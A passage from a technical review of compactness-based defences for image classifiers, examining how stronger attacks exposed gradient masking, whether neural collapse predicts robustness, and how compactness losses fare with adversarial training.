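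### More classes than dimensions

A space with P dimensions can contain at most P mutually orthogonal vectors, so an orthogonal head needs K ≤ P. The doubling rule also needs P to be a power of two, so Xu and colleagues enlarged the embeddings of their MNIST network from 200 to 256 numbers. Image classifiers usually have enough dimensions, but small networks with many classes may not.

It is unclear how much accuracy suffers when an embedding has too few dimensions for the class vectors to be orthogonal. Hoffer and colleagues froze the heads of two ImageNet networks with embeddings of 512 and 256 dimensions, far too few for 1,000 orthogonal vectors, and reached the same validation accuracy as with learned heads. Pernici and colleagues argue that forcing several classes into a common subspace does reduce accuracy, and propose other frozen arrangements. One, the orthoplex, uses both directions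 along each axis, so P dimensions fit 2P classes, all at least 90 degrees apart. Another uses the 2^P corners of a cube. Ten dimensions would be enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but neighbouring corners would be only 37 degrees apart.

### Similar classes

Like a simplex, an orthogonal head has difficulty with similar classes. Xu and colleagues admit that their assumption would look unreasonable for thousands of fine-grained categories, and suggest deriving the arrangement from the data.

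The clearest example comes from language, where Hoffer and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word from a vocabulary of about 33,000, with embeddings of 512 numbers. The model did poorly when they used frozen random orthogonal projections as the word vectors. It did much better with frozen vectors from word2vec, a method that gives related words similar vectors. With these, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 81.2, compared with 74.1 when it learned all its vectors. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the random projections did poorly mainly because they ignored how words are related, although having far more words than dimensions was also a handicap.

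The orthogonal projection loss is less strict because it only adds a penalty to cross-entropy, which can still keep related classes somewhat closer together if that helps. Ranasinghe and colleagues also point out that random mini-batches prevent the loss from forcing every pair of classes to be exactly 90 degrees apart. This may be why the loss improves accuracy on ImageNet, whose classes include many breeds of dog.

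## What stronger attacks found

Most of the accuracies under attack given so far come from the people who designed the defences. Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of three compactness defences, apparently all trained on clean images alone, to below 1% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | Reported under weaker attacks | AutoAttack |
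|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal classifier | 92.62 | 78.85 | 0.00 |

Croce and Hein attacked the first two, both 110-layer networks that the designers had released. Xu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own 32-layer network. An ordinary network also gets 0.00% in their test, so the orthogonal head added no robustness at this budget. Xu and colleagues still recommend the version trained on clean data as a "temporary" defence for cases where clean accuracy or low compute use matters most. This recommendation is hard to accept because anyone can download the attack that defeats the defence.

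Croce and Hein do not say whether the prototype conformity network they tested was trained on adversarial examples, but it probably was not. In the paper by Mustafa and colleagues, the network trained on clean images keeps 27.2% and 32.6% accuracy under two iterated attacks, while the adversarially trained versions keep at least 42.5%. On their code page, Mustafa and colleagues list 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD for the loss, and provide adversarial training in separate scripts. If the network was adversarially trained, the 0.28% result is even worse.

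### Logits too far apart

AutoAttack's four attacks give very different results on the Max-Mahalanobis network. Accuracy is 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, four points below clean accuracy, but 35.82% under the Square Attack and 0.00% under APGD-DLR. The Square Attack is black-box, yet it lowers accuracy by over 50 points more than the white-box cross-entropy attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

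The cause is the scale of the logits. When the evaluators behind *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* inspected a network trained with this loss, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. These values follow from the geometry if each logit is minus the squared distance to a class centre. An embedding on its own centre is at distance 0 from it and at squared distance 222.2 from the other nine. (Plain distances, which the paper prints, would give only about −15.)

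A gap of 222 gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶. Networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero.

Moving the embedding a little does not help. Suppose it travels in a straight line from its own centre toward a wrong one and has covered a fraction t of the distance. The gap between the two logits is then

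222.2 · (1 − 2t)

The wrong class's probability stays at zero until this gap falls below about 103, at t = 0.27. The boundary is at t = 0.5, so the attack gets no gradient until the embedding has moved more than halfway to the boundary.

The orthogonal classifier has nearly the same geometry and shows the same signs. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, Xu and colleagues measured 89.61% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 0.92% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares logits directly. Their ℓ∞ accuracy was 78.68% after 20 steps and 78.85% after 50, which passes the usual check for convergence. But an attack without a gradient converges immediately, so stable accuracy is little evidence of robustness unless the attack was making progress.

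### Aiming at the wrong centres

An obvious remedy is to divide the logits by a large constant, which restores the gradient without changing any prediction. The evaluators tried this, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. One possible reason is that too large a constant makes all ten probabilities nearly equal. For squared-distance logits, the attack pushes the embedding in the direction

Σ_k p_k μ_k − μ_y

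The simplex centres add up to zero, so with equal probabilities this direction is −μ_y. The embedding moves straight towards the origin, where all ten classes tie, rather than towards the nearest wrong class. It has to move 10 units to reach a boundary this way, although the nearest boundary is 7.45 units away.

The evaluators then dropped the softmax altogether. For each wrong class j, they looked for a perturbed image x' that minimises

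‖f(x') − μ_j‖²

and counted the defence as beaten if any of these attempts changed the prediction. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. This objective has no vanishing gradient on a clean image, because the pull on the embedding is proportional to its distance from the target centre.

Attacking the difference between two logits works too. With centres of equal length, the difference between a wrong logit and the right one is

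‖z − μ_y‖² − ‖z − μ_j‖² = 2 (μ_j − μ_y) · z

For a given wrong class, the logit difference is linear in the embedding z, so its gradient with respect to z is the same everywhere and points directly across the boundary between that class and the correct one. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on the logit difference, accuracy was between 0.47% and 1.88%, depending on the step size and whether the attack used momentum.

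These results cover only one perturbation budget. Pang and colleagues measured larger Carlini-Wagner perturbations with the loss, which suggests it may still help against much smaller changes than this budget allows. But such an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a defence can raise that limit just by making the search harder.

A related defence by Verma and Swami failed in a similar way. It gives each class a fixed codeword of zeros and ones, trains several networks to predict the digits, and chooses the class with the closest codeword. The codewords act much like fixed class centres. The implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The evaluators removed the unnecessary steps and attacked the difference between logits, and accuracy fell from a reported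 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted a success at any step.

### Why the designers' tests missed the weakness

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the original paper on the Max-Mahalanobis loss has no analysis of adaptive attacks, and that its PGD attack maximises the cross-entropy. But in that paper, Pang and colleagues describe adaptive versions of all their main attacks and give the formulas.

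Pang and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, as their reported accuracies indicate, but the attacks were badly aimed. Cross-entropy attacks leave the 110-layer network with more than 85% accuracy, so the 31.4% they reported for this architecture must come from a different objective. The evaluators' starting figure of 24% probably also comes from Pang and colleagues, since they reported 24.8% for a 32-layer network under adaptive PGD.

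Their untargeted PGD pushes the embedding away from the centre of its correct class, which may bring it no closer to a decision boundary. The attack also starts weakly, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the embedding, z − μ_y, is close to zero on a clean image that the network has learned well. The evaluators generally advise using a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always correspond to a stronger attack, and distance from the correct centre is not such a loss.

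Their targeted PGD left 26.6% accuracy on the 32-layer network, even though its objective differs from that of the successful attack only by a factor of ½. The evaluators' attack probably did better because it tried all nine wrong classes and needed only one success per image. If nine attempts each failed independently on 26.6% of images, all nine would fail on only about seven images in a million. Real attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but the calculation shows how much testing a single target can overstate robustness.

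The appendix by Pang and colleagues contains the right objective, the difference between two logits, which they call the optimal choice for making the network predict a wrong label. However, they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which measures Euclidean distance. PGD, the momentum attack and the black-box SPSA attack all used simpler objectives, so Pang and colleagues never tested the best objective with the ℓ∞ budget used for their headline results.

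The supporting checks could not reveal this. In one, Pang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two-dimensional embeddings and plotted the path of each attack. Their objectives moved the embedding much more efficiently than cross-entropy did, but cross-entropy has almost no gradient here, so outperforming it is weak evidence of a strong attack. The transfer tests used adversarial images generated on other networks, which work only if both networks share a weakness.

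A black-box result is also only an upper limit on robustness. Square Attack left accuracy at 35.82%, above the 31.4% that the designers reported, so on its own it would have seemed to confirm their figure. The limit can be far too high. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% when Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and used ten random starts instead of one, though they measured the second figure on only 500 images.

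### Steps that were too small

AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone cuts the accuracy of the network trained with the prototype conformity loss to 8.16%, so attacking with cross-entropy does not explain the network's apparent robustness. APGD-DLR and FAB cut accuracy to about 1%, while Square Attack, a black-box method, leaves it at 33.91%. White-box attacks are expected to do more damage than black-box ones when a network does not mask its gradients, and Mustafa and colleagues had reported the same pattern as evidence against masking.

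Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with 100 steps, five random starts and three step sizes, given here as multiples of the budget ε. The table shows accuracies in per cent and includes the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Attack objective | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | Cross-entropy | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |
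| Prototype conformity | Logit difference | 18.27 | 14.75 | 4.42 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Cross-entropy | 85.72 | 85.73 | 85.67 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Logit difference | 1.88 | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Logit difference | 45.98 | 45.82 | 47.47 |

Changing the attack's objective greatly affects the results for the Max-Mahalanobis network, while changing the step size has little effect. For the prototype conformity network, the step size has a large effect and the objective has little. Neither change matters much for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

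Mustafa and colleagues had used ten steps of size ε/10. The table shows that more steps of that size would have lowered accuracy further, but only to about 17%. A step of 2ε is so large that it moves every pixel value to one end of its permitted range. Croce and Hein liken this to an informed random search. They suspect that it works best against defences that have distorted the loss surface so that normal gradient steps perform badly. If so, this network masks its gradients after all, but without showing the standard signs.

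The adaptive attack by Mustafa and colleagues kept the same short search, so it could not have exposed this problem.

### Tests for a new defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, evaluators substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they tested. Nearly all the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but the successful attacks were consistently simpler and mostly used gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and the evaluators conclude that such tests cannot be fully automated.

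For a compactness defence, the failures above suggest at least these tests:

- Run PGD on the difference between logits, aimed at every wrong class in turn. On the prototype conformity network, switching APGD-DLR from an untargeted search to nine targets lowered accuracy from 4.54% to 1.13%.
- Attack the embedding directly by pulling it toward each wrong centre. If the defence has no centres, the target can be the embedding of a real image from another class. The evaluators used this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier built on the features of a pretrained network, and it succeeded every time. A loss that acts at several depths calls for the same attack at each depth.
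- Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and count how many entries of the image gradient are exactly zero. Predictions stay the same, so if accuracy under attack falls, the original figure was too high.
- Vary the step size as well as the number of steps, from about ε/10 to 2ε, with several random starts.
- Run AutoAttack and publish the result of each of its four attacks, since the combined figure hides the disagreements that point to masking.
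- Raise the budget until the defence must fail. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% at this budget, which proves that their attack was failing.
- Attack an ordinary network whose logits have been multiplied to match the scale of the defended one. Any apparent robustness that this control gains comes from the arithmetic and has nothing to do with compact features.

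## Whether measured compactness predicts robustness

Most of the evidence suggests that tight clustering of a network's embeddings does not predict robustness. Ordinary networks can form extremely tight clusters without being robust, and some robust networks form much looser ones. If compactness did predict robustness, measuring it would be a quick way to check a defence, because it takes one pass through a set of clean images, while attacking a defence properly takes a lot of work. Such a link would also support the idea behind compactness losses.

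### Ways to measure a cluster

The within-class standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance from an embedding to its class mean. It depends on the scale of the embeddings, so Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compare the spread with the separation of the classes:

variance ratio = average of ‖z − μ_y‖² / average of ‖μ_k − μ‖²

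Here μ_k is the mean embedding of class k and μ is the average of the class means. Huang and colleagues used a similar comparison, the silhouette coefficient, for point clouds.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, rescale every embedding to length 1 and average the cosines between pairs:

compactness score = ½ (1 + average cosine within classes)

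separability score = ½ (1 − average cosine between classes)

A small example can show which measures change under shrinkage. Suppose class A has embeddings at (4, 3) and (4, −3), and class B has embeddings at (−4, 3) and (−4, −3). We can shrink them by halving every coordinate, or by halving only the vertical coordinates, which leaves the class means unchanged.

| Measure | Original | Everything halved | Only the spread halved |
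|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class standard deviation | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance ratio | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Silhouette coefficient | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Compactness score | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Separability score | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Only the standard deviation changes under shrinkage, and it falls by the same amount when the classes really do tighten.

The scale-free measures can still fail to detect merged classes. Suppose five of ten classes share one point and the other five share the opposite point. The compactness score is 1 and the variance ratio is 0, which are their best possible values. The cosine between two classes is 1 if they share a point and −1 if they do not, so the average is −1/9, exactly as in a simplex. The separability score is therefore 0.556, the best possible for ten classes. Yet a head can classify at most 20% of the images correctly. The silhouette coefficient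 reveals the merger because it compares each class with its nearest neighbour.

Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Li, Xiao and colleagues, who trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with cosine logits multiplied by a scale factor γ. The table shows their results for cross-entropy, with accuracies in per cent.

| γ | Compactness, training | Separability, training | Accuracy, training | Compactness, test | Accuracy, test |
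|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.526 | 26.24 | 0.889 | 25.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 54.28 | 0.829 | 44.18 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.555 | 99.97 | 0.821 | 78.95 |
| 64 | 0.766 | 0.221 | 100.0 | 0.685 | 77.46 |

Compactness is an unreliable guide even to clean accuracy. At γ = 0.5, both training scores are almost perfect, yet the network misclassifies nearly half of its training images. The network with γ = 64 has the loosest clusters and classifies every training image correctly. Li, Xiao and colleagues say the errors at γ = 0.5 arise because a small γ leaves the logits so close together that slight disturbances change their order. Merged classes would also explain the errors, since keeping ten classes apart barely lowers the loss when γ is small. At γ = 0.1, the lowest cross-entropy is 2.203 for a simplex and 2.208 for two opposite points, compared with 2.303 for a trivial collapse.

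### Neural collapse

Ordinary networks form tight clusters without a compactness loss if they are trained for long enough. The features of each class gather at their mean, and the class means form a simplex. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and observed it in three kinds of network on seven datasets. They also found that the head's weight vectors line up with the class means, and that the head comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

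They measured how much the classes tightened with a refined variance ratio, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K. Σ_W is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which serves as division here. The ratio measures spread only in directions in which the class means differ. In the four-point example it is zero, because each class spreads vertically while the means differ horizontally. Once the head's weight vectors have lined up with the means, spread in the other directions doesn't affect the head's output either.

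Papyan and colleagues also argued that neural collapse makes networks more robust. For each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, they ran DeepFool on 100 test images and recorded the length of the perturbation it needed relative to the length of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the gain. DeepFool also measures the robustness of collapsed networks poorly, so the rise may partly reflect the attack becoming less effective as training went on.

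The collapse is also largely confined to training images. Hui and colleagues found that the variance ratio of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 collapses on the training set but not on the test set. They argue that full collapse on test images is impossible in practice, because it would put every new image on the point of its correct class. A network trained on only ten images would then contain the best possible classifier. They also found no sign of a weaker form of collapse, in which a new image may land on the point of a wrong class. With more training data, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser.

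Other measurements also show that embeddings of new images can be widely spread. In the network with γ = 2, the average cosine within a class is 0.998 on training images but only 0.642 on test images. Wang measured the angle between embeddings and class prototypes for a 50-layer network on ImageNet validation images. It averaged 66.8 degrees for the correct class and 90.0 degrees for the wrong ones. That difference can be enough to pick the right class, but the embeddings are far from converging on a single point. A defence has to protect new images, so a class radius measured on training images is a poor guide to the margin that an attacker faces.

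### What an attack does to the clusters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the connection directly. They trained an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, for 400 epochs, which was long enough for neural collapse. They then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255 and measured the embeddings again.

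The attack cut accuracy to 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the collapse had disappeared, and they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex. Random noise of about the same size per pixel as the attack hardly changed the clusters.

Grouping the same images by predicted class restored most of the structure. The attacked images that the network called "dog" had a mean embedding in nearly the same direction as the mean of clean dogs. For comparison, Su and colleagues note that 0.2 radians is 11.4 degrees, while two class means in a ten-class simplex are 96.4 degrees apart. They call this movement to another class's centre "cluster leaping". It occurred even though the attack was designed only to lower the probability of the true class. The leaps were imperfect, since the new groups varied in length and were less concentrated than the clean ones.

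They also ran targeted attacks that moved every class to the next one in a fixed order, to keep the groups equal in size. All of these attacks succeeded. Again, the new class means had uneven lengths, but the angles between them were nearly equal and close to those of the clean simplex.

Cluster leaping fits the margin-Lipschitz inequality. A perfectly tight class has a feature margin of D/2, half the distance between two centres. If a permitted perturbation can move an embedding to another centre, the encoder turns that perturbation into a shift of length D, twice the margin. Tightening the clusters further would not help, because their radius is already close to zero. A weak attack or masked gradients are also unlikely to explain this result, since plain PGD on the cross-entropy was enough to produce it.

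### Robust networks with and without collapse

Su and colleagues repeated the measurements for two kinds of robust training, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES takes the cross-entropy on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and for its attacked copy. The table summarises the results for the training images.

| Training | Resists the attack | Clean embeddings | Attacked embeddings |
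|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Collapse to a simplex | No collapse by true class |
| Adversarial | Yes | Collapse to a simplex | Collapse to the same simplex, with more spread |
| TRADES | Yes | Far less collapse, no simplex | Far less collapse, no simplex |

The first two rows have nearly the same clean geometry but differ sharply in robustness. If anything, the adversarially trained clusters were looser than the ordinary ones. The difference was in where the attacked images landed, which no measure computed only on clean images can show.

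TRADES networks are robust even though their within-class spread, relative to the separation between classes, is roughly ten times that of adversarially trained networks. Su and colleagues conclude that neural collapse is unnecessary for robust classification. Ordinary networks, which are compact on clean inputs but not robust, show that such compactness is not sufficient either. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses a loss on the embeddings for a different purpose, cites these results as a reason to test robustness separately.

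Feature collapse measured on attacked images is more relevant to robustness, but it can also mislead when those images come from the training set. The adversarially trained networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but on attacked test images their accuracy was below 40% and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Late in training, their accuracy on attacked test images rose while the angles between class means moved further from those of a simplex.

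The results held for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and for ℓ2 attacks. The clusters of an ordinary network broke up gradually as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training with larger budgets preserved progressively more of the structure under an 8/255 attack.

### Detecting attacks from earlier layers

An attacked image has to leave its own cluster at some layer of the network. Su and colleagues computed class means at every layer of the ordinary networks and classified images by the nearest mean. In the early layers, this method still classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly. However, the attack had targeted the output of the whole network, so the result shows only that its perturbations did not fully transfer to the early layers. An attacker who knew about the nearest-mean classifier would target that classifier.

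In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the same idea, using a 20-layer residual network whose last few layers had all collapsed. The detector computes the cosine between an image's features and each class mean after each block of layers, then combines the cosines over several blocks into one score per class. A clean image should stay close to one class throughout, whereas an attacked image starts near its true class and ends near another, so its highest score should be lower. The detector flags an image as adversarial if its highest score is below 0.6855.

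The detection method flagged 80.28% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10. Two details suggest that this success did not come from collapse. Sun and colleagues left the collapsed layers out of the detection score because similarities there were too high to be useful. The same method also worked about as well, with 82.8% accuracy, on an ordinary 18-layer network without marked clustering. Sun and colleagues say that the collapse is not a critical influence.

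Detecting an attack is also easier than recovering the right answer. Flagging an image is enough if the system can refuse to classify it, but robust accuracy counts only correct classes. For flagged images, Sun and colleagues let three middle layers vote on the class:

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer, collapsed | Ordinary | 92.03 | 4.91 |
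| 20-layer, collapsed | Layer voting | 82.77 | 44.17 |
| 20-layer | Adversarial training | 77.64 | 52.94 |
| 18-layer | Ordinary | 92.24 | 4.90 |
| 18-layer | Layer voting | 80.01 | 46.10 |
| 18-layer | Adversarial training | 78.48 | 50.74 |

On the collapsed network, the method detects 80% of attacked images but classifies only 44% correctly. It also raises many false alarms. Unflagged images keep their original prediction, so the 9.3-point loss in clean accuracy means the detector flagged at least 9.3% of clean images. For the 18-layer network, it flagged at least 12.2%.

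The figures under attack are probably too high. Sun and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing clean and attacked images, and the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked images, although they describe the method as needing no prior information about attacks. They used 20-step PGD to attack only the original network, without targeting the detector or the vote. An adaptive attack would push the features toward one wrong class at every depth, which would keep the path consistent and cause the middle layers to misclassify the image as well.

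### Correlation and intervention

Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness of Dynamic Feature Aggregation to its tighter clusters. The classes had contracted more than the embedding space as a whole, so overall shrinkage doesn't fully explain the tightening.

The evidence that compactness leads to robustness is much weaker. It rests on a comparison of two networks that also differ in their heads, their logit scales and their use of mixed images, and the attacks behind the robustness figures had not converged. The adversarially trained network in the same experiment was 44 points more accurate under 16-step PGD, so measuring its compactness would be an obvious further test. If compactness were the explanation, that network should have the tightest clusters. Su and colleagues found looser clusters after adversarial training, which suggests that it might not.

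Comparing more networks is of limited help. Huang and colleagues found that networks with higher silhouette coefficients were more accurate under attack, but much of that trend comes from their own method. *RDI* (2025) proposes a robustness metric based on the average distance from an image's outputs to the centre of its class. The metric groups images by predicted class, so an image in the wrong cluster can still count towards compactness.

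*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a clearer correlation for a different kind of compactness. It estimates the number of dimensions of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. Among CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and robust ImageNet models followed the same pattern. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 models, two estimates of the number of dimensions were about 250 and 150, compared with 10 and 24 for natural images. This measure covers inputs far from any photograph, where a network may behave quite differently than on its training data. Nobody had trained these models to reduce the number of dimensions, so the reduction may be a result of robust training rather than the reason it works.

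To test whether compactness causes robustness, researchers have to vary compactness and keep the rest of the training the same. Existing interventions offer little evidence that it does. Networks trained on clean images with the fixed-centre and prototype losses, which were meant to tighten classes, scored below 1% under AutoAttack. Latent point collapse made clusters much tighter, but the only evidence for its robustness comes from DeepFool. *CCAR* argues that the shape of the collapse matters more than its degree, and that confining each class to its own block of dimensions leaves low-energy regions that absorb perturbations. Measuring the spread of each class would not test this hypothesis.

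Varying the scale factor γ of Li, Xiao and colleagues would be a convenient way to test whether compactness predicts robustness. Changing γ from 64 to 2 raises the compactness score from 0.766 to 0.999 on training images and from 0.685 to 0.821 on test images, while accuracy on both stays almost the same. The attack would have to use differences between logits, because γ also changes the scale of the logits and could otherwise mask the gradients.

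## Compactness losses combined with adversarial training

In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the training images at each step. A compactness loss can then pull the embeddings of the perturbed images, as well as the clean ones, toward their class centres. This loss is low only if embeddings stay near their centres when the images change slightly, which a compactness loss on clean images alone does not require.

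This also makes the margin argument more direct. For an image x of class y, let R be the largest distance from the class centre that an attacker can reach within the budget:

R(x) = max_{‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε} ‖f(x') − μ_y‖

Let R(x) be the largest distance from its class centre that the embedding of image x can reach under a permitted perturbation. If R(x) is less than D/2, where D is the smallest distance between two centres, no permitted perturbation can change a nearest-centre prediction. R(x) is at most r + Lε, where r is the class radius, L is the encoder's sensitivity and ε is the maximum perturbation size, so lowering R(x) limits r and L together. R(x) depends only on how the encoder behaves near x, so it doesn't require a bound on the whole encoder. But training can only estimate R(x), because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and R(x) may be larger for new images than for training images.

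### The worst-case compactness loss

Xu and colleagues put this quantity into their loss. They freeze the orthogonal head and train the encoder to minimise the average over the training images of

(1/P) · { α ‖f(x) − w_y‖² + (1 − α) max_{‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖f(x') − w_y‖² }

P is the number of dimensions of the embedding. The weight α divides the loss between clean and perturbed images. At α = 1 the second term disappears and only the clean loss remains. The network trained with that loss had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. As α approaches 0, almost all of the pull acts on perturbed embeddings.

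Ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, approximate the maximum. They push the embedding away from its own centre, as Pang and colleagues' untargeted PGD does, even though such a movement need not cross a class boundary. This flaw matters less in training than in testing, because penalising harmless movements makes the training requirement stricter than necessary. The attack may still miss a perturbation that does cross a boundary.

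The new term can also give a collapsed encoder a lower loss than one that is accurate on clean images but vulnerable to attack. With ten orthogonal centres of length 10, and leaving out the factor 1/P, a constant encoder has an average loss of 90 at any α. An encoder that puts every clean image exactly on its centre but lets an attacker move every embedding to another centre has a loss of (1 − α) · 200, which is 170 at α = 0.15. The constant encoder therefore has the lower loss whenever α is below 0.55. Fixed centres still give collapse a higher loss than robust classification, but the encoder has to resist a good share of the attacks before separating the classes gives a lower loss than collapse.

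In practice, Xu and colleagues' network learned to separate the classes. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with several values of α. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for AutoAttack.

| α | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78.48 | 43.89 |
| 0.05 | 78.43 | 44.41 |
| 0.15 | 80.43 | 44.15 |
| 0.2 | 81.21 | 43.64 |
| 0.3 | 81.70 | 41.42 |
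| 0.4 | 80.74 | 39.37 |
| 0.5 | 81.84 | 36.43 |
| 1 | 92.62 | 0.00 |

Robust accuracy falls by almost five points as α rises from 0.15 to 0.4, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as stable for α between roughly 0.1 and 0.4.

The same architecture trained with standard PGD adversarial training reached 79.42% accuracy on clean images and 42.99% under AutoAttack. At α = 0.15, the proposed method scored 1.0 point higher on clean images and 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack, a difference small enough for chance to matter. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 43.5% and 44.2% as the length of the weight vectors varied from 7 to 13, except at length 12, where it was 40.06%. If that figure is not a misprint, two nearly identical training runs can differ by three times the reported gain.

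At a budget of 16/255, weaker attacks make the benefit look larger than it is. The orthogonal head leads PGD training by 8.2 points under 20-step PGD but by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack. TRADES does better than both under AutoAttack, with 14.49% against 12.31% for the orthogonal head. The method also takes about as long to train as other forms of adversarial training, so it loses the shorter training time of clean-data defences.

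### Fixed centres and triplets under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues also trained an adversarial version of their Max-Mahalanobis network, which pulls embeddings toward fixed simplex centres. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.48%, below the 55.0% they reported but far above the 0.00% of the version trained without adversarial examples. The scale problem still made cross-entropy a poor attack on the network's logits, which are based on squared distances. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 57.07%, compared with 49.73% for the black-box Square Attack and 43.50% for the attack on differences between logits.

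Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, dispense with centres and compare three images at a time. The anchor is a perturbed image, the positive is an image of the same class, and the negative is an image of another class. The triplet loss for embeddings a, p and n is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is a distance and m a margin. It is zero once the perturbed image is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least m. If all embeddings are equal, the loss is m, so trivial collapse does not minimise it. Mao and colleagues add this loss to adversarial training with cross-entropy.

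The next table compares these networks with others from the same period that used no compactness loss. Accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. A wide residual network labelled 34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in a standard residual network.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, trained by Xu and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 79.42 | 42.99 |
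| Orthogonal head, α = 0.15 | ResNet-32 | 80.43 | 44.15 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 43.48 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Triplet loss | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 86.21 | 47.41 |
| PGD, later public release | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 49.25 |
| PGD, stopped before overfitting | Wide ResNet 34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |

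Only the first two rows come from one set of experiments with the same architecture. Comparing the Max-Mahalanobis network's 43.48% with the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues puts the fixed centres at a disadvantage, because ResNet-32 has roughly a hundredth as many weights as the wide network. The fixed centres are half a percentage point ahead of the PGD-trained ResNet-32, but different groups trained those two networks.

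The triplet network is 3.4 points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. This gap can't be attributed to the triplet loss alone, because the groups trained their networks separately and details of ordinary adversarial training matter at least as much. The later public release reached 49.25% with plain PGD training on a different architecture. Stopping training earlier and widening the network gave 53.42%, and extra images gave 59.53%.

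### Local and global compactness

Two distances are relevant to an attacked image: how far its embedding moves from that of the clean image, and how far the clean embeddings of a class lie from one another. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, penalise them separately. Their local term is the average of

‖f(x) − f(x')‖

over clean images x and their attacked copies x'. It resembles the pivot loss of Na and colleagues, but without the square and with PGD perturbations in place of one-step ones. The global term compares pairs of training images i and j in a mini-batch:

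w_ij ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖

The weight w_ij is 1 if the two images share a class and about −0.01 otherwise, so minimising the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

With ten equally common classes, a random pair has different classes nine times out of ten. Let d_w be the average distance within classes and d_b the average distance between images of different classes. The global term is then about

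0.1 d_w − 0.009 d_b

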